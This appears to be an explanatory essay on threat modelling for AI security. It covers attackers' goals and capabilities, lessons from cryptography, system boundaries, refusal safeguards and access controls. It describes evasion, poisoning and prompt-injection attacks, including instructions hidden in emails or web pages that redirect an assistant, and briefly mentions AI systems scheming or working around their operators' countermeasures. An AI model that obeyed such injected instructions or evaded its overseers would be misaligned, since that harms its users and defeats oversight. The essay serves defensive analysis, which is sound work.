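# Specifying the system and the attacker's goal when analysing security threats to AI

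## What a threat model is

A threat model describes which system someone wants to protect, who may attack it, and what those attackers want, know and can do. It is a basic tool of computer security. An analyst can use it to define what would count as a successful attack and then look for one. Threat models apply equally to machine learning systems, from spam filters to assistants that browse the web and run commands, though these systems differ from ordinary software in what is worth protecting and how attackers can get in.

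### Learned models

Most present-day AI systems contain a learned model, a function whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, write such a model as a function h of an input x and a list of adjustable numbers θ, called parameters or weights. Training determines those numbers. To build a malware detector, for instance, developers collect programs labelled malicious or harmless, and an algorithm adjusts θ to bring the model's outputs closer to the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on examples they kept out of training. After that, θ usually stays fixed, and the model produces outputs for new inputs, often as a probability for each class. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself, since the model is given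 part of a passage and has to produce the rest.

A model usually runs as part of a larger pipeline. In the one that Papernot and colleagues describe, a sensor or database supplies raw input, software converts it into numbers, the model computes an output, and another program or a person acts on it. For example, a car might brake because a classifier labelled an image as a stop sign. Here, *model* means only the trained component, and *system* means everything inside the boundary under analysis, which may also include data, software, people and permissions.

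### Three people at one door

An *asset* is whatever the defender wants to protect, such as money, private data, a place in a ranking or a model's weights. A *vulnerability* is a weakness through which an attacker can reach the asset. A *threat* is an event that could harm the asset, and the threats that matter here are attacks. *Risk* combines the extent of the threat with the severity of the outcome. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, takes this definition of risk from NIST's general framework for AI risk.

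A locksmith rating the front-door lock of a rented house could reach a different verdict for each person who might act against the tenant. The tenant has a laptop and some private letters, and a skilled person would need ten minutes to pick the lock. A burglar who wants the laptop has no key and cannot kneel at a door on a lit street for that long, so the lock keeps him from entering through the door. He may try the kitchen window instead, whose loose latch is a vulnerability of the house even if the lock is perfect. A lodger who wants to read the letters has a key, so a lock twice as hard to pick would not stop her. The landlord wants the tenant out after a quarrel over the rent. He can fit a new lock while the tenant is at work, and the better that lock is, the worse for the tenant. Risk is a separate matter. If the house were in a village that had not seen a burglary in thirty years, the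 window latch would be just as weak, but the laptop would be much safer.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) argue in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that any meaningful discussion of security needs a clear description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The *goal* is the outcome in the world that the attacker wants. A spammer, for example, wants sales, and the spam filter's mistake is only a step towards them, although research papers often give the mistake as the goal.

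The attacker's *knowledge* ranges from *white-box*, where the attacker knows the model's internals, to *black-box*, where the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. Black-box attackers also vary in how many queries they can make and whether they see the model's probabilities or only its final label. White-box knowledge is a very strong assumption, and the main reason for making it, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is to test a system against the worst case.

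*Capability* is what the attacker can change or do. An attacker may control some of the training data, its labels, the source code, or the model's parameters. Many can only submit queries, as any customer can. A threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, and Serban and colleagues warn that the description may not match any real attacker. Whether it is realistic depends on the application.

An older scheme sorts attacks by the property they damage. *Confidentiality* holds when people without permission cannot learn protected information, *integrity* when they cannot make the system behave as they choose, and *availability* when the people entitled to the system can use it. The lodger reading letters attacks confidentiality, the landlord with his new lock attacks availability, and a lodger who altered a letter would attack integrity. Papernot and colleagues apply the scheme to machine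 learning, where confidentiality concerns the model's structure and parameters, which may be valuable property, and the training data, which may include patients' records. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs the attacker chooses, and an attack on availability keeps users from getting meaningful outputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers in the field tend to call confidentiality "privacy". The term then covers the theft of model weights as well as the exposure of patients' records.

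Four kinds of attack come up often. *Evasion* means crafting an input that a trained model will handle wrongly. *Poisoning* means altering the data that a system learns from or later consults, so that it behaves wrongly. *Model extraction* means recovering details of a model's architecture or weights, for example from its answers to many queries. *Prompt injection* means placing instructions in content that a language model reads, so that it acts for the attacker. These terms describe methods, and attackers can use the same method for different goals. Vassilev and colleagues' index of attacks on generative AI lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy, and misuse, where misuse means that a user gets a system to help with harm that its operator forbids.

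### The precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers faced the same difficulty earlier and settled on a standard wording. In their university textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell describe how people used to design ciphers ad hoc, judge them by how complicated or clever they looked, and eventually see them broken. Modern practice begins with a two-part definition. A scheme is secure for a given task if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break", where the break is what counts as a successful attack and the power is what the attacker may do and how much computing time the attacker has.

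Defining what counts as breaking a system is harder than it looks. When Katz and Lindell ask students to define secure encryption, the students often begin by requiring that no attacker can find the secret key. But a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted would meet this requirement, since nobody could learn the key from it. The next attempt is to require that no attacker can recover the message, but a scheme that reveals nine-tenths of the message would still pass. An employment contract is mostly standard text, so the salary could easily be in the exposed part. A stricter requirement is that no attacker can learn any single character, but a scheme could meet it and still leak whether the salary is above $100,000. Katz and Lindell instead require that an attacker cannot compute any function of the message from the encrypted text.

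That definition goes back to *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), which requires that an attacker who has the encrypted text can efficiently work out nothing about the message that they couldn't have worked out without it. One of its examples is a game of cards over the telephone. An encryption method might make it infeasible to recover the exact card but still reveal its colour, which would void the game. The public-key methods of the time could allow such leaks, because a function can be hard to reverse as a whole while some facts about its input remain easy to compute. Those methods also turned a given message into the same encrypted text every time, so Goldwasser and Micali added coin tosses to give each message many possible encryptions. They also specified the attacker's power. Their proof covers attackers with feasible amounts of computing time, and for the concrete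 version of the scheme it assumes that a certain problem in number theory is hard. Their earlier conference version, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982), states at the start that the attacker has the encryption algorithm and the encrypted text.

A toy cipher shows why the attacker's power matters as much as what counts as a break. Two people share a secret key, a digit picked at random, and one wants to send the other a single-digit message. The sender adds the key to the message and transmits the last digit of the sum. With message 7 and key 5, the sum is 12, so the sender transmits 2. An eavesdropper who sees the 2 learns nothing about the message, however fast their computer, because each of the ten possible messages fits exactly one key and all the keys were equally likely. The message could be 7 with key 5, 8 with key 4,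 or 0 with key 2.

Now suppose that the attacker can also get the sender's machine to encrypt a digit they choose under the same key. The attacker submits 0 and gets back 5, which is the key. Subtracting 5 from the overheard digit, 2, and adding ten because the result is negative, gives the original message, 7. So the cipher is perfectly safe if the attacker can only overhear one message, but gives no protection if they can also submit one. Using a new key for every message would block this attack, so the description of the system should include the rule for using keys as well as the arithmetic.

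Cryptographers call the second situation a chosen-plaintext attack. US Navy codebreakers used one in May 1942, when they suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages stood for Midway Island. They had the island's garrison send a false report that fresh water was running low, and soon afterwards the Japanese reported in code that AF was short of water.

Two further habits from cryptography are relevant to AI. The first is to assume that the attacker knows the system's design. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design, so that only the key has to stay secret, and *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* treats this as a working rule. The white-box assumption is similar but stricter, since a white-box attacker may know everything about the model. The second habit is to limit the attacker's powers but assume nothing about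 strategy, because attempts to predict what attackers will try have a poor record. A threat model defined this way therefore covers an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

A security definition can still leave out attacks that are possible in practice. Katz and Lindell mention that manufacturers put encryption schemes with sound security proofs on smart cards. Attackers measured how a card's power consumption fluctuated during encryption and used those measurements to work out the key. The proof and the definition contained no errors, but the definition did not cover attackers who could measure the card's power consumption.

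Machine learning uses the vocabulary of this tradition but lacks most of its guarantees. Vassilev and colleagues say that many cryptographic algorithms have been proven secure in an absolute, information-theoretic sense, while the widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs. This slightly overstates the security of cryptography, since most modern schemes, as Katz and Lindell explain, are secure only if some unproven assumption holds. But a cryptographer can at least state the assumption and let others try to refute it. Defenders of learned models mostly adopt measures because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

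### Security and accidents

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. Its example is a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line might corrupt the message, Alice can append a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob can recompute it to see whether anything changed. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters messages on purpose, because unlike noise she can react to the defence by computing a new checksum for her altered version. Alice then needs an authentication code, which depends on a secret key that Eve does not have.

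*Introduction to Modern Cryptography* points out that typical users, unlike attackers, are not trying to make software fail, which is why ordinary software gets by with many bugs. The gap between ordinary use and attack is wider for learned models because their accuracy is an average. Training aims at a small expected loss, E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where ℓ is the size of model h's error on an input x with true label y, and the average runs over a fixed distribution of inputs. Papernot and colleagues stress that the standard theoretical guarantee concerns only this average. A model can be badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur and still score close to 100 per cent. Suppose that a spam filter errs on one message in a thousand. That may be tolerable as an accident rate, but a spammer who finds one such message can send it to a million people, and the inputs that reach the filter then no longer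 follow the distribution on which its accuracy was measured.

The line between safety and security blurs in several places. Someone who hijacks a self-driving car commits a security breach, and the crash that follows is a safety failure. According to Serban and colleagues, inputs built to fool a classifier interest researchers both because attackers might use them and because they reveal a fragility that could keep a model out of some applications even if there were no attacker. Lin and colleagues observe that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety, whereas Vassilev and colleagues leave failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, out of their taxonomy. Sorting by intent is also awkward because the same false medical advice is a safety matter when a model produces it on its own and a security matter when somebody tricked the model into it.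 Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives, where an AI system pursues something its designers did not want, under safety, although a system that worked around its operators' countermeasures would behave much more like an adversary than like random noise.

Many researchers agree that, at least for deliberate attacks, a security analysis has to start with a threat model. Papernot and colleagues hold that the security of any system is measured against the attacker goals and capabilities it is meant to withstand. *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One* (Mohaisen and Chen, 2019) argues that nobody can understand the security of a learning algorithm before formulating a threat model, and that the algorithm should be viewed as part of the system that uses it. In its strongest form, the claim is that the question "is this AI secure?" has no answer until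 someone names a system and an attacker's goal.

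## Naming the system: the model, the product and its surroundings

An analyst can draw the boundary of an AI system in at least three places. The *model* is the trained function alone. The *product* is the model plus what a developer builds around it, such as the software that prepares inputs and acts on outputs, other models, filters, tools, user accounts and limits on use. The *deployment* is the product in use in a particular setting, including the users, the staff who oversee the product, its permissions, its physical surroundings and the procedures people fall back on when something goes wrong.

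### How the boundary changes the attacks

In a bank machine that accepts cheques, for example, the model turns a photograph of the handwritten amount into a number. The product adds a camera, a cash dispenser and software that credits the customer's account. The deployment adds the customers, a teller who looks through the photographs the next morning, and the bank's procedure for reversing payments.

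If the analysis covers only the model, an attacker has to find pen strokes that the model misreads. If it also covers the product, the attacker could instead deposit one cheque at two machines whose software does not compare records. If it covers the deployment too, the attacker could forge a cheque that the model reads correctly, or talk the teller into approving it. A wider boundary can also remove attacks, because a misread amount gains the attacker nothing if the teller reverses the payment before the attacker can withdraw the cash.

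The same holds for accidents. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the harm from an unsafe action depends on where it happens. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

The parts around a model give a product both weaknesses and defences. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe attacks they developed, with full access, against their own organisation's systems, which had millions of users. The vulnerabilities were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For instance, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next received data outside its valid range and behaved erratically, which gave attackers information about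 the system. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. But attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew all the software and the model's weights, so Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a product should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. A model with fixed weights cannot do this by itself because it keeps no count of earlier attempts.

Developers do not always say what they count as part of the system. Google DeepMind wrote a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, to show that a model was incapable of scheming. Scheming here means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the published case left unclear whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools,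 guardrails and *scaffold*, the code that lets a language model carry out a series of actions. The case applied to "internal deployment" but did not fully describe which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight. A language model that cannot scheme in a chat window might be able to if it has a memory and access to employees' files, so readers need to know which of these systems the argument covers.

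A system can also be a component of a larger one, sometimes built by another company. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) points out that the system under examination may be a bare model or an agent with its own scaffold and guardrails, and that the agent plus the safeguards around it can become the system at the next level up. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that a company that builds on someone else's language model may have no control over when that model changes. A conclusion about the company's product can therefore stop being valid even if the company has changed nothing. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) calls for documenting whole systems because the *model cards* that developers publish cover only individual models.

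### Stop signs, licence plates and cheques

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues examined the scenarios that researchers cited as reasons to study *adversarial examples*, inputs an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the research on defences assumed that the attacker could make only tiny changes to an input. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether an attacker with the aims described in those scenarios would choose that method.

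The most common scenario is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car's classifier fails to recognise it. Suppose an attacker wants cars to crash at a junction. Altering the sign this way takes expertise and may not work on the model in the car. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. It also works on a perfect classifier. If the sign is lying on the ground, a classifier that reports no stop sign ahead is correct, so no attack has occurred if the system is defined as the model alone.

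Defending the classifier against subtle alterations would not stop this attacker. Signs also blow over in the wind, some junctions are missing signs, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. The car's designers therefore have to build controls that cope with missing and misread signs even if nobody attacks. Gilmer and colleagues add that a classifier that resists subtle alterations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs is not obviously an improvement.

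A car may still stop at an altered sign that fools its model. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs from three published attacks, filmed them on a road from distances of 4 to 45 metres, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software. The most effective attack had a 71 per cent success rate against the detector, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, because the tracking software always registered the sign in time to stop. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake. One attack cut detection from 80 to 38 per cent between 20 and 25 metres, but the detector still found the sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Speed also affects the outcome. In a simulation in *On the Semantic AI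 Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), one of three attacks could make the car run the sign, but only at 10 miles per hour.

Attackers can use the same knowledge. When Wang and colleagues designed an attack around the whole car, accounting for its braking distance and how large the sign appears to the camera as the car approaches, the rate of violations rose by around 70 per cent.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from real cars. It tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. One likely reason is that once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign's type and position in memory until it has driven past.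 An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the car has n chances to detect a sign and that an attack succeeds at each independently with probability p. The hiding attack then works with probability pⁿ and the fake sign with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.5 and n is 10, the hiding attack works about once in a thousand tries, and the fake sign fails about once in a thousand. A 50 per cent success rate against the model is therefore nearly useless for hiding a stop sign, but it is enough to make a car brake for no reason almost every time.

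Altered signs can still be a threat. The attack worked very reliably in two of the 30 combinations, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against one commercial car on the road. But nobody could have identified the vulnerable cars from the model-level success rates.

Licence plates raise a different issue, which is whether a person will check the software's reading. A driver who wants to avoid tickets from traffic cameras could alter the plate so that the software misreads it. Making the alteration subtle has some value, because police who stop the car for another reason might notice an obvious one. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can contest it in court. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a misreading would achieve nothing except a human review. A retractable cover, fake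 mud or a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate in photographs would suit the driver better, since it would defeat the reviewer as well as the software.

This conclusion depends on how the camera's operator works. If the operator discarded every photograph that the software could not match to a registered car, fooling the model would be enough. The altered plate, useless before, would then be a good attack on the same model.

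An attacker could write the amount on a cheque so that the machine reads a larger sum than a person would. If the bank credits that sum at once, the attacker may be able to withdraw it before anyone checks. But a teller who compares the photograph with the transaction will see that they don't match and reverse the payment. In an ordinary forgery they do match, because the software and the teller both read the same false amount. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that ordinary forgery, which already happens, may therefore be more attractive to criminals.

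The presence of staff can also determine what form an attack must take. Researchers had made glasses that could make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. At a checkpoint with a guard, Gilmer and colleagues expect an intruder to prefer a good prosthetic disguise, because it would fool the guard as well as the camera. If there is no guard, the intruder can wear anything that fools the camera. Gilmer and colleagues offer all these cases as sketches and do not claim to know every relevant fact about the systems, so a bank or a camera operator would have to check them against its own procedures.

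### Is safety a property of the model?

In these examples the attacker is someone outside who sends the system a deceptive input. In misuse the attacker is the user. Developers often respond by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this cannot do most of the work. The title speaks of safety, but the essay is mainly about misuse. Its argument has five steps:

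1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on its context, which includes who asked for it, why, and what they combine it with.
2. The model does not have that context, because an attacker can use the model without supplying it.
3. If a harmful request and a harmless one look the same, a safeguard inside the model must refuse both or answer both.
4. Refusing both usually costs too much, because most such requests are legitimate.
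5. Most defences against misuse therefore have to sit outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself might contain only a reminder that a project deadline is close and a request to click on a link, like the emails colleagues send each other every day. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write any emails. Email scanners and blacklists of malicious web addresses can examine the link, so Narayanan and Kapoor would place the defence in those tools.

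They make the same argument about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false would still summarise true news stories, and the attacker could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

The claim that the model lacks context is the easiest to dispute because it depends on the system. It is true of a chatbot that receives one request for one email, but an agent that builds the web page, writes the email and sends it to a list of strangers has much more context. Attackers can still often deprive the model of that context by dividing the work among separate sessions or models, so that none of them handles the whole plan.

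Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks such as prompt injection. They exclude people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. They also say that sexual material depicting children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised are problems regardless of what anyone does with them. They still see some use in training models to refuse requests.

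Narayanan and Kapoor's essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as a further exception. After a reader objected, they corrected it, accepting that such images follow the general rule because the model has no information about whether the person in the picture consented. They still think a model should refuse all nude images, since this does less harm than refusing to write emails. So a safeguard inside the model can make sense even when the model lacks context, provided that refusing legitimate requests does little enough harm. The argument therefore depends on its fourth step, and its conclusion will differ from one kind of request to another.

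O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system or deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss where someone can judge whether an AI system is safe, while O'Keefe discusses where someone should act to make it safer. Fitting a better lock can make sense even though nobody can judge a house's security from the lock alone. The papers still differ in emphasis, since Narayanan and Kapoor hold that defences against misuse belong primarily outside the model, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

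*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) takes a stronger position than either. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that claims about software safety are meaningless without the context in which the software operates, it concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many safety-critical uses, it recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse together with their surroundings. Its conclusion goes further than Leveson's premise supports. If safety depends on context, nobody can certify a general-purpose model for every use, but a hospital or a bank could still examine its own deployment of that model.

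### Released weights, and content that is always harmful

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer then cannot suspend accounts, inspect queries or impose a filter that users cannot delete, so any protection it supplies has to be in the weights. But users can train the weights further until the model stops refusing, which makes this safeguard easiest to remove when the developer has no other. Open weights therefore give O'Keefe less support than they first seem to, even though the model is the only place left where the developer can intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related concession when they say that developers can enforce a ban on nude images inside the model "at least for closed models".

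Their own proposals for released models do not rely on the developer. For example, a scanner can block a phishing email whether its author used an open model, a closed one or none. They also recommend measuring *marginal risk*, which is the risk a release adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing models and other tools. Using a framework developed with a larger group, they judged in 2024 that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but added substantially to the risk of people making intimate images of others without consent. The judgement about vulnerabilities was based on the models of that time, so it needs to be revisited as models improve.

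This approach works best if a defender can intercept the output downstream. Phishing emails pass through mail servers, but an intimate image that someone makes at home and shows to a few classmates may never pass through anything a defender controls. In that case, there is nowhere outside the model to put a defence, and the remaining choice is whether to release the weights at all.

Sexual images of children are unacceptable in any context, so a model can refuse to produce them without knowing anything about the user, and both sides can agree that a safeguard inside the model makes sense. Memorised copyrighted text is a less clear exception, because the person asking might own the copyright. Even for sexual images of children, though, a user who has the weights can remove the refusal as easily as any other. Developers can make removal less useful by keeping such images out of the training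 data, but a determined user could add images of their own.

### Where a safeguard could get its context

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most safety evaluations examine isolated prompts and responses, although safety in use depends on who the users are and what they want. A model could pass such an evaluation by refusing anything that sounds dangerous, but be useless to a pharmacist with a good reason to ask.

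The difficulty is greatest for *dual-use* knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about how human antibodies recognise viruses. A student might ask it, but so might someone who has split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. Wybitul examines whether three existing kinds of safeguard take context into account, and where that context comes from.

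*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, for students and attackers alike, but many methods only hide it. *Safety training* teaches a model to refuse some requests. It takes account of context, but the model has to infer that context from what the user writes, and anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory. Separate filters on inputs and outputs have the same weakness if they judge only the text. On this analysis, the second step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is flawed because models do receive context, although attackers can invent it.

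A product can supply context that the user did not write. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* stresses that prompts, retrieved documents, tools and working procedures strongly shape a model's behaviour. A hospital could instruct its assistant that every user has logged in as a pharmacist. That would help against a patient who pretends to be a pharmacist, but not against an attacker who sets up a fake hospital, because the model cannot check the instruction.

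*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on the training data, on the weights, and on inputs, outputs and actions after deployment, because each fails in its own way when used alone. It still lists dual-use knowledge as an open problem. Combining the three kinds of control will not provide reliable evidence about the user if none of them has that evidence to begin with.

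Wybitul proposes getting the evidence from verified credentials. The product would first sort the model's output into a risk category and then check whether the user has permission for that category. There would initially be two categories. The first, covering everyday questions and general programming, would need no verification. The second, covering advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, would need proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution, such as a work email address together with confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. Third parties that already verify identities would check the credentials. The product would refuse users who lack the required credential and tell them which one they need. It would allow doubtful cases, with extra logging and a later review, and refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

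The sorting is itself difficult, because a separate filter has to be fast. Developers may therefore make it smaller than the model it monitors, and the larger model can then produce text whose meaning the filter misses. Wybitul suggests building the classifier into the model. During training, only examples from a risky field such as virology would adjust a small module inside the model, and a gate would learn to open whenever the model needed that module. When the gate opened, software outside the model would check the user's credentials and stop the answer if the user lacked them. This fits O'Keefe's view that both levels have a part, since the model would detect the subject and the product would check who is asking. But the design is theoretical, and researchers have yet to show that it works in large language models.

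Wybitul acknowledges that the scheme would reduce privacy, give people without an institution unequal access, and cause friction whenever the classifier wrongly flags a harmless answer. The scheme also needs a product that the user cannot alter, because someone who runs released weights at home can leave out the software that controls access. A credential identifies a user but gives little evidence of their intentions, so a malicious employee of a recognised laboratory would pass the check. The proposal would log verified users' requests in the background, which could help investigators trace the employee later but would not stop the model from answering.

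## Naming the attacker and the goal

A threat model has to state who the attackers are and what outcome they want. That outcome is easy to confuse with the model error that helps bring it about, and with the technique that produces the error.

Suppose someone wants to block a motorway. Papernot and colleagues point out that images that force a self-driving car to stop immediately could halt all the traffic behind it. The outcome is the blocked road, the error is detecting an obstacle where there is none, and the technique might be projecting an image or printing it on a sheet. The same error would suit a competitor who wants to embarrass the car's manufacturer, or a passenger who wants a minor collision so they can make a claim. Someone who only wants to block the road could do it without attacking the car's AI, for example by parking a lorry across the road.

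Causing a misclassification is therefore rarely anyone's final goal, though there are exceptions. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had posted on Twitter after fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog. One showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume. For these users, the error was the goal. Gilmer and colleagues also define an attack's success as a labelling error, but they treat this as an assumption to check. If the attacker has an easier route that needs no labelling error, the definition has probably missed something important about the system's security.

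Even when a model's errors help an attacker, usually only one kind does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that the detector labels harmless. Someone who wants to infect computers gains nothing when the detector labels a harmless program malicious, but a software company would benefit from that error if it wanted customers' computers to block a rival's program.

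### Kinds of goal

An attack is *targeted* if it succeeds only when the model gives one particular wrong answer, and *untargeted* if any wrong answer will do. Some goals fall between the two. At a supermarket till that identifies fruit by camera, a prankster who wants to hold up the queue would succeed with any wrong label, but a shopper who wants to pay less needs the label of something cheaper. If the model has only two labels, as a malware detector does, the distinction disappears and only the direction of the error matters.

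An attack that causes one specified error also satisfies an attacker who would accept any error, so causing some error should never be harder than causing a specified one. Gilmer and colleagues point to a published defence whose reported results showed the opposite. They take such results as a sign of incomplete testing, for instance because the attack algorithm got stuck before it found the errors.

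In research on poisoning, "targeted" describes which inputs the attack affects. Vassilev and colleagues use *targeted poisoning* for attacks that make a model mishandle a few chosen inputs, and *availability poisoning* for attacks that make it worse for everyone. An applicant who wants a bank's model to approve one loan would use targeted poisoning, while someone who wants the bank to abandon the model would use availability poisoning.

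The number of victims also affects how reliable an attack has to be. A spy who wants one minister's emails must get instructions into something the minister's AI assistant will read, and the assistant must then follow them. A fraudster who sells fake concert tickets can put similar instructions on a popular web page and wait. If 100,000 people's assistants read the page and 99 per cent of them ignore the instructions, the fraudster still reaches 1,000 people.

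Some attackers need to succeed only once, and others have to keep succeeding. A thief who unlocks a stolen phone once can copy everything on it, while someone who wants to advertise through a social network for months has to get past its filters repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues note that defenders have a significant advantage if the attacker has to move first, because they can collect the attacker's inputs and train a new model on them. Retraining after a successful attack is too late to protect the data on the phone. It also works less well if the attacker designs each new input around the current model, since the inputs then have no fixed pattern to learn.

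Attackers' goals also differ in the kind of harm intended. For *predictive* models, which classify things or forecast quantities, Vassilev and colleagues keep to the three traditional security properties, listing availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise as the attacker's possible objectives. In one form of availability breakdown, the attacker submits inputs that make the model take unusually long or use an unusual amount of energy.

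For *generative* models, which produce text, images or other content, the taxonomy adds misuse as a fourth objective. Cisco, which employs one of the taxonomy's authors, notes that the edition before the 2025 one already had this category.

An attacker could pursue all four goals against an assistant that reads its user's email. A stranger's message could contain instructions that send the assistant off on a long, pointless task, make it recommend a fraudulent product, or make it forward private emails to the stranger. In those three cases the user is the victim. In the fourth case, the user asks the assistant for help with a crime, which its operator forbids. If the assistant complies, it is still working normally, its answer may be accurate, and it has leaked nobody's secrets. Putting this case in a separate category makes it clear that the attacker is now the user and the victim may be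 someone who has never used the system. An analyst could also call it an integrity violation, since the system is doing something its operator did not intend.

Vassilev and colleagues do not divide misuse by type of harm, because the techniques for getting around restrictions are much the same whatever the restriction forbids. This is reasonable in a catalogue of techniques, but a threat model also has to specify the type of harm, because it can affect whether the attacker recognises a successful attempt. A user who wants an insulting poem can try a hundred times and will know when an attempt has worked, but one who wants instructions for making a poison may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

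The four objectives also don't specify what the attacker ultimately wants. Someone who steals a company's emails might want to blackmail its director or to trade shares before the company publishes its results. Keeping the emails secret until the results come out is enough to prevent the trading, but the director may want hers kept secret for life. Which objectives apply also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Papernot and colleagues observe that integrity and privacy make sense for both a model alone and the whole system, but that availability is ill-defined for a model in isolation.

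### What the attacker's input must still do

The goal also determines which inputs are useful to the attacker. Piracy is the clearest example in Gilmer and colleagues. A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid for it. The streaming site runs software that compares each stream with the copyrighted one and shuts down any that match. The pirate needs the software not to recognise the stream, and it doesn't matter which wrong answer the software gives instead.

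The pirate can make large, obvious changes to the picture because only the viewers have to accept them. The viewers want to see the fight for free and will put up with odd cropping, a wide border, or a shaky recording of someone's television. Gilmer and colleagues cite a news report about pirates who hid films inside 360-degree videos on YouTube. The pirate still has to keep the fight watchable, because changes that make it impossible to follow will lose the audience, even though the software may fail to detect the stream.

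A defence that withstands only subtle changes would therefore not stop the pirate. A human moderator might, since anyone who looked at the stream would recognise a boxing match. The limit would be different if the pirate wanted to sell the same footage to a broadcaster as an official recording, because it would then need to look untouched.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five constraints on the attacker's input, which differ in whether the attacker can choose a starting point and in what the result must look like or do:

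- *Indistinguishable.* The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect. This would follow from a goal that fails as soon as anyone notices a difference from the original.
- *Content-preserving.* The attacker again receives an input, but may change it in any way that keeps its content. The pirate is in this position, because viewers have paid nothing to see some other fight. So is someone who wants to humiliate a particular person by posting intimate pictures, which must still clearly show that person.
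- *Non-suspicious.* The attacker may produce any input that looks genuine to a person. This suits a goal that someone on the spot could frustrate, such as walking past a guard.
- *Content-constrained.* The attacker may start from anything, but the result must contain or do something in particular, which is the payload constraint. Malware must still run and do its damage, and a spammer's email must still carry the advertisement. A troll who wants to get objectionable pictures onto a social network can pick whichever picture gets through.
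- *Unconstrained.* Any input will do. The phone thief can hold anything up to the camera, because nobody else is looking.

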